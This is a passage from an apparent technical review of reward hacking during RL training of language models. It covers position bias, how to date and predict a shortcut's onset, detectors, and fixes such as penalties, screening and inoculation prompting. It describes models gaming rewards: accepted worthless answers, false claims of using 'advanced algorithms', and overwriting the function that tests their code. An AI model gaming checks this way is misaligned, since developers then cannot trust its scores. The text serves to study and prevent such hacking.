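EIS-GRPO divides the usual number of samples between the two orders, so it adds almost no training time. However, it needs at least 32 samples per pair, so it could still require more computation than a GRPO run with small groups. PA-GRPO samples eight answers in each order, or 16 for a pair of responses. For four-option questions, it uses the four rotations and one reversed order, for a total of 40 answers per question. Using all 24 possible orders would require 192 answers. When Zheng and colleagues tried that, computation increased almost fivefold, and consistent accuracy on TinyMMLU, a small version of MMLU, rose from 75.0% to 77.0%.

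The reward in *J1* needs both orders of each pair but no further samples. ConsistRM stores past labels and runs a separate model to measure how similar the critiques are. All of this extra work happens during training. Using the trained judge once per pair takes no more computation than before, although checking for remaining inconsistency still requires a second reading in the other order.

A judge that scores each response separately can't be biased by the order of the responses. *J1* trained such a judge with the same pairwise labels, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. The 8B version was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and gave both responses the same score on 9.4%. The pairwise judge with the consistency reward had a consistent accuracy of 43.9%.

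Most of that advantage also comes from consistency. If coin flips decided the ties, the separate-scoring judge would be right on about 58.5% of pairs, almost the same as the pairwise judge's 58.3% averaged over both orders. The separate-scoring judge prefers the worse response on 36.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge does so in both orders on 27.3%. At 70B, the separate-scoring judge was right on 65.0% of PPE Correctness pairs, compared with a consistent accuracy of 61.2% for the pairwise judge. Both scored 60.0% on JudgeBench.

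## Dating the onset and choosing when to intervene

A developer who notices a position bias during a training run can correct the model, return to an earlier checkpoint, or start again. The choice depends partly on when the bias began, and different rules for recognizing a bias can place its start at different points in training.

### Two rules applied to one log

Mishra and colleagues dated the onset to the first checkpoint at which a model chose option A on at least 75% of shuffled validation questions, averaged over seeds.

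In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) dated the onset by a sustained rise in worthless answers accepted as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They trained a model on math problems, and a second model judged which answers to accept. Every 10 steps they sampled 200 answers and counted the accepted worthless ones of each kind. They set the onset at the first of two consecutive evaluations where the share of one kind was at least five percentage points above its share at step 0.

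Here is an invented log from a run on always-A questions, tested on shuffled ones.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-A rate | 27% | 29% | 36% | 41% | 78% | 93% |

Under the sustained-rise rule, the onset is step 40, because the rates at steps 40 and 60 are both above 32%, which is five points higher than 27%. Under the fixed-level rule, it is step 80. The preference is already growing at step 40, but the model could still score up to 89% on the shuffled test, compared with at most 47% at step 80.

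The sustained-rise rule gives less warning than these dates suggest. Nobody can know at step 40 that the rise will last, so the alarm comes at step 60, 20 steps before the fixed-level rule's alarm.

The measured onset also depends on the size of the margin. It moves to step 60 with a margin of 10 points instead of five, and to step 80 with a margin of 20. Using a fixed level instead misses a bias that levels off at 60%, and if a model starts training at 80%, it puts the onset at step 0 even though training has changed nothing.

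*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depends less on a single threshold. It dates the onset to when the training reward diverges from a cleaner measure of quality and the shortcut also becomes common. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the onset that occurs most often. For position bias, the two signals could be the option-A rate and the gap between accuracy on questions in their training order and accuracy on shuffled copies. Onset times in the paper varied a lot between biases, with a preference for a certain tone appearing early and self-praise later, so the onset of one shortcut is a poor guide to the onset of another.

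### False alarms, checkpoint spacing and seeds

The five-point margin suited the original experiment because each kind of worthless answer started at no more than a few percent of answers, so chance moved its measured share by only about one point. But an option-A rate starts near 25%, and with 135 questions its standard error is 3.7 points.

Suppose a model's true option-A rate stays at 25% and each evaluation is an independent sample of 135 answers. A later evaluation will then be at least five percentage points above the first about 18% of the time. Requiring two such results in a row reduces false onsets, but the chance of at least one is still about 17% over five evaluations and about 39% over 30, the number in each of Lyu and colleagues' runs. A false alarm with a 75% threshold is practically impossible, because it would take 102 A answers out of 135.

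Many of these false alarms occur because the measurement at step 0 is too low by chance, which makes every later checkpoint look raised. If the starting rate were known exactly, the chance of a false onset over five evaluations would fall from 17% to about 3%, so it makes sense to give the starting model a much larger test than the later checkpoints.

Using the same questions each time also lowers the chance. If an unchanged model's answer varies between A and another option on 20 of the 135 questions and stays the same on the rest, the chance falls to about 1%.

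If the two tests are independent, the rise in the invented log is only about 1.6 standard errors at step 40 and about 2.5 at step 60. An alarm of that strength justifies running a larger test before discarding any training. With 800 questions at each checkpoint, the same 14-point rise would be about six standard errors.

Widely spaced checkpoints can remove the advantage of the sustained-rise rule. If the program had saved only steps 0, 40 and 80, the onset would still be step 40, but the confirming evaluation would come at step 80, when the model already chose A 78% of the time. Some shortcuts also spread faster than a 20-step interval can show. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, most of the rise happened between about steps 16 and 24 in both seeds tested. One way to limit the number of evaluations is to save checkpoints often but test only some of them, then test the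 ones in between if an alarm occurs.

Even closely spaced checkpoints date the onset of only one run, and onset can differ between runs of the same recipe. *SimHack* trained 10 runs for each of eight recipes and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, all of it due to chance, since the runs in each comparison shared a recipe. Some runs may also never reach the onset threshold. *SimHack* assigns these the last training step, which makes them look like runs whose onset came at the end of training. Reporting the share of runs with an onset alongside the median step avoids this confusion.

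### Predicting the onset before training

Lyu and colleagues also tried to predict which loophole a model would exploit first. GRPO can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = answers per step × how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded examples it should produce per step at the start of training. In one run, the model wrote 256 answers per step. It falsely claimed to have analyzed the problem with "advanced algorithms" in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted that claim 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3. The judge accepted another empty claim of correctness 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.59% of the answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first.

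Worthless answers were too rare in the original model for exploitation to arise naturally, so Lyu and colleagues added them to a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning, in different amounts for different patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern it had seen most in the supervised stage. That was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the model wrote most often in only two.

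The timing was harder to predict. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The two-strategy model predicts the same relationship when the habit starts out rare, because the time to reach a threshold is then roughly 1/(2Dx₀), where x₀ is the habit's starting probability. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve to the main runs and used it to predict onset in six new runs with only two added patterns. All six onsets fell inside the 90% windows, but the windows were wide. For the run described above, the window ran from step 44 to step 153, the central prediction was step 82, and onset came at step 60. All six onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the central prediction.

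*SimHack* found that a higher starting rate of hacking did not always mean an earlier onset. This seems to contradict the result from Lyu and colleagues, but they kept the training recipe nearly constant, while *SimHack* varied the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt and the order of the questions. Its simulator takes these factors into account. After being fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%.

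Neither method has a published test on position bias, and exposure would probably be less informative there. A lone "{" is so rare that a model may never discover that it earns reward, whereas every model already answers A some of the time. If a habit of choosing A produced 5% of 256 answers to always-A questions, those answers would earn 12.8 rewards per step. No pattern in the main runs took hold at an exposure below 1.92, and 12.8 is well above that, so failure to discover the shortcut should rarely be what prevents position bias.

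A second score from Lyu and colleagues may carry over better, because it compares the shortcut with the model's other answers:

expected advantage = p(s − q)/√(q(1 − q))

Let p be how often the model uses the shortcut, s how often the shortcut earns reward, and q the average reward across all the model's answers. When the correct answer is always A, s is 1, and each A the model picks out of habit has an expected advantage of about 0.47 if the model starts at 82% accuracy, or about 1.22 if it starts at 40%. On shuffled four-option questions, s is 0.25, so the expected advantage at 82% accuracy is −1.48 and training should weaken the habit. A developer could estimate p by counting how often the starting model picks A in all four rotations of a question.

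The score fits another of their results. They trained on hard problems, which the original model usually got wrong, and easy ones, which it usually got right. All the exploitation occurred on the hard problems, where an accepted worthless answer received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on the easy ones.

Exposure at the start is also a weak predictor of what happens after a model learns its first shortcut. In three of the four runs where the judge found the first pattern less convincing than its rival, the rival had replaced it by step 300. A position bias could be replaced in a similar way. If the correct answer is usually A and is always the longest option, a model might first learn to choose A and later switch to choosing the longest option. It would then choose A less often without reasoning any better.

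### Correcting a model that already chooses A

Mishra and colleagues trained their always-A models for another 200 GRPO steps on shuffled questions, with the same reward. The table compares the results with those of models trained only on shuffled questions.

| Model and measure | Shuffled training only | After always-A training | After 200 more steps on shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, right reasoning but wrong option | 0% | 19% | 0% |
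| Llama 3.1 8B, same | 0.5% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, same | 0.2% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, option-A rate on MMLU | 24–32% | 72–80% | about 84% in two of three seeds |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful career chosen when at A | 4% | 84% | 70% |

The first three rows use the program that checks the last number in the reasoning. By this measure, the correction worked on math questions for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B but only partly for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama's recovery was less complete when measured by the language-model judge. Its figure fell from 29% to 11%, while the figure for the model trained only on shuffled questions was 2%.

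The results outside math were worse. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no lower than before the correction. Two Llama 3.2 3B runs chose it on 76% and 72%. The fall from 84% to 70% on the career question could be chance, since each figure comes from 50 samples of one prompt. When the harmful career was option B, the corrected model never chose it, so the remaining problem was a preference for A.

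GRPO may have had little signal to learn from when the correction began. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of the shuffled math questions. If that rate applied to every question, 92% of groups of eight answers would be all A's and so produce no advantage. At the rates in the invented log, the share of all-A groups would be almost zero at step 60, 14% at step 80 and 56% at step 100.

This doesn't explain why a model would improve on math but not on MMLU. Perhaps it learned to read the options in math problems but kept its habit elsewhere. A developer who tested the correction only on math could release a model that still favored A on other subjects. Adding shuffled questions from several subjects to the correction might help, but Mishra and colleagues used only math.

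### Early commitment as a warning sign

A model that relies on a shortcut may settle on its answer before it has done any reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. It cuts off the model's reasoning after each step, forces an answer, and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few next tokens. A model that works through a problem tends to become more confident as it goes, while one that relies on a shortcut is often confident from the start.

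One test of the detector resembles the always-A experiment. It used GRPO to train models on math questions whose index number was secretly the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the detector scored a shortcut response higher than a genuine one in about 87% of comparisons. Sampling eight answers at each cut-off point did slightly better, at 92%, but took about 11 times as long.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on several checkpoints and found that shortcut reasoning was harder to detect when the model had only begun to exploit the hint, and became easier as the shortcut took over. An early warning has to work before the shortcut takes over, so these results give no reason to expect this method to provide one.

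A version designed for position bias might do better, since confidence alone can't distinguish a habit of choosing A from an easy question that the model solves at once. The tester could force an early answer under every order of the options and check whether the model still chooses A. The average probability of A in these forced answers would also vary less than a count of final choices. It might rise before the rate of final A answers does, or rise without ever affecting the final answers because the reasoning overrides it. Measuring both at closely spaced checkpoints during a run would show which happens.

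Other methods try to estimate how often a model takes a shortcut before the shortcut is common enough to appear in ordinary samples. The research group EleutherAI starts the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to produce that text itself. Early in training, the resulting estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Such a method is less necessary for position bias, because a model chooses A often enough to count directly.

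### Before training, at the first rise or after collapse

No published study appears to have applied the same correction to a position bias at different points in a training run. The closest comparison is Xu's *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, which studies a shortcut in which the model ignores the order of a video's frames. The shortcut score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. Xu took checkpoints from before, during and after the shortcut's rise and trained each for 50 more steps with the same penalty on correct answers that ignored frame order.

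When the penalty was applied before the rise, the score fell from about 0.76 to 0.60. Applying it during the rise brought the score down to between 0.74 and 0.78, and applying it afterwards left the score between 0.78 and 0.88. Without a penalty, the score plateaued at 0.91.

Another run in the same paper applied the same penalty from the beginning, but the shortcut still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. An early penalty therefore doesn't always prevent the shortcut, and a late one might achieve more if it ran for longer than 50 steps. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the test videos, which was 61% in that run and 82% without a penalty. These are single runs of one model.

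*Steering RL Training* compares kinds of intervention instead of starting times. Its model, Qwen3-4B, learned to write code for programming problems, but could also earn full reward by replacing the function that tested its code. Without an intervention, the model discovered this after about 80 to 100 steps in every run and eventually did it 79% of the time. The benchmark tested three main remedies, with three seeds each:

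- A penalty subtracts reward from answers that a monitor flags as cheating.
- Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then removes that instruction for the test.

With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept cheating near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%, and the models learned to program at least as well as one trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, a penalty based on 90% accuracy failed in one of three runs, and screening by a language model failed in two of three. Most runs either had almost no cheating or reached rates of 40–60%, so a single seed could easily be misleading. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. In a follow-up with ten seeds per condition, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward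 Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simple penalties gave limited protection and that including easier problems reduced hacking.

A penalty for choosing answers by position would have to make that strategy less rewarding than reading the options. Suppose the correct answer is always A, a model that reads the options is right 80% of the time, and the penalty for a detected positional answer equals the reward for a correct one. If the monitor never flags a content-based answer, it must catch more than 20% of the positional ones. But either strategy can produce a correct A, so the monitor would have to test the model on the same question with the options reordered. A developer who has the reordered questions can train on them instead, which removes the incentive without a monitor.

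The table compares the three times for intervening, using the invented log for the cost of returning to step 20.

| Time | What it needs | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A count of where the correct answers stand, shuffled options and a test of the starting model | Little preparation and no lost training | The developer overlooks a pattern in the data or the reward |
| First sustained rise, confirmed at step 60 | Frequent tests on shuffled questions and saved checkpoints | 40 steps | The alarm is false, or the chosen checkpoint already has a slight bias |
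| After collapse, at step 80 or later | Shuffled questions and tests on other subjects | At least 60 steps, or 200 extra steps in the always-A experiment | The bias persists outside the training subject |

Intervening before reinforcement learning is the easiest option when the cause is a visible imbalance in the answer key. It can also help with behaviors that come from an earlier training stage. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that removing cheating examples from the supervised data kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, while penalties and special prompts during reinforcement learning kept it below 20%.

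A developer can also set the order of the training questions in advance. *SimHack* used a simulator to choose four orderings, and in real runs the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. Putting easy questions first tended to make the onset earlier. *SimHack* suggests that this is because the hard questions are then grouped at the end, where correct answers are rare and compete less with the shortcut. Reordering only delays a shortcut that still earns reward, so it is no substitute for shuffling the answer options.

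Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint undoes later changes to the weights, including changes that would affect other subjects and whatever the model had learned about the task since then. The earlier checkpoint needs its own large test, because 29% at step 20 could be chance or the beginning of the bias. In this log, restarting from step 0 instead of step 20 would repeat only 20 more steps. If the run used LoRA adapters, as the always-A experiment did, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

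If training then continues on the same always-A questions, the bias will probably return. When the cause is unknown, a developer could rerun training from the earlier checkpoint several times, changing only the seed. If the bias returned in nearly every run, that would suggest the data or the reward caused it. If it returned in only a few runs, or favored different positions across runs, random drift would be a more likely cause.

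To make the missing comparison, a researcher could take the same checkpoints from an always-A run at steps 20, 60 and 100, train each for 200 steps on shuffled questions, and test all three on math and other subjects. A fourth run with shuffled questions from the start would show how much bias remains without always-A training. The comparison would need several seeds. Because the later checkpoints would have had more training in total, it should also include versions that all stop at the same total number of steps.
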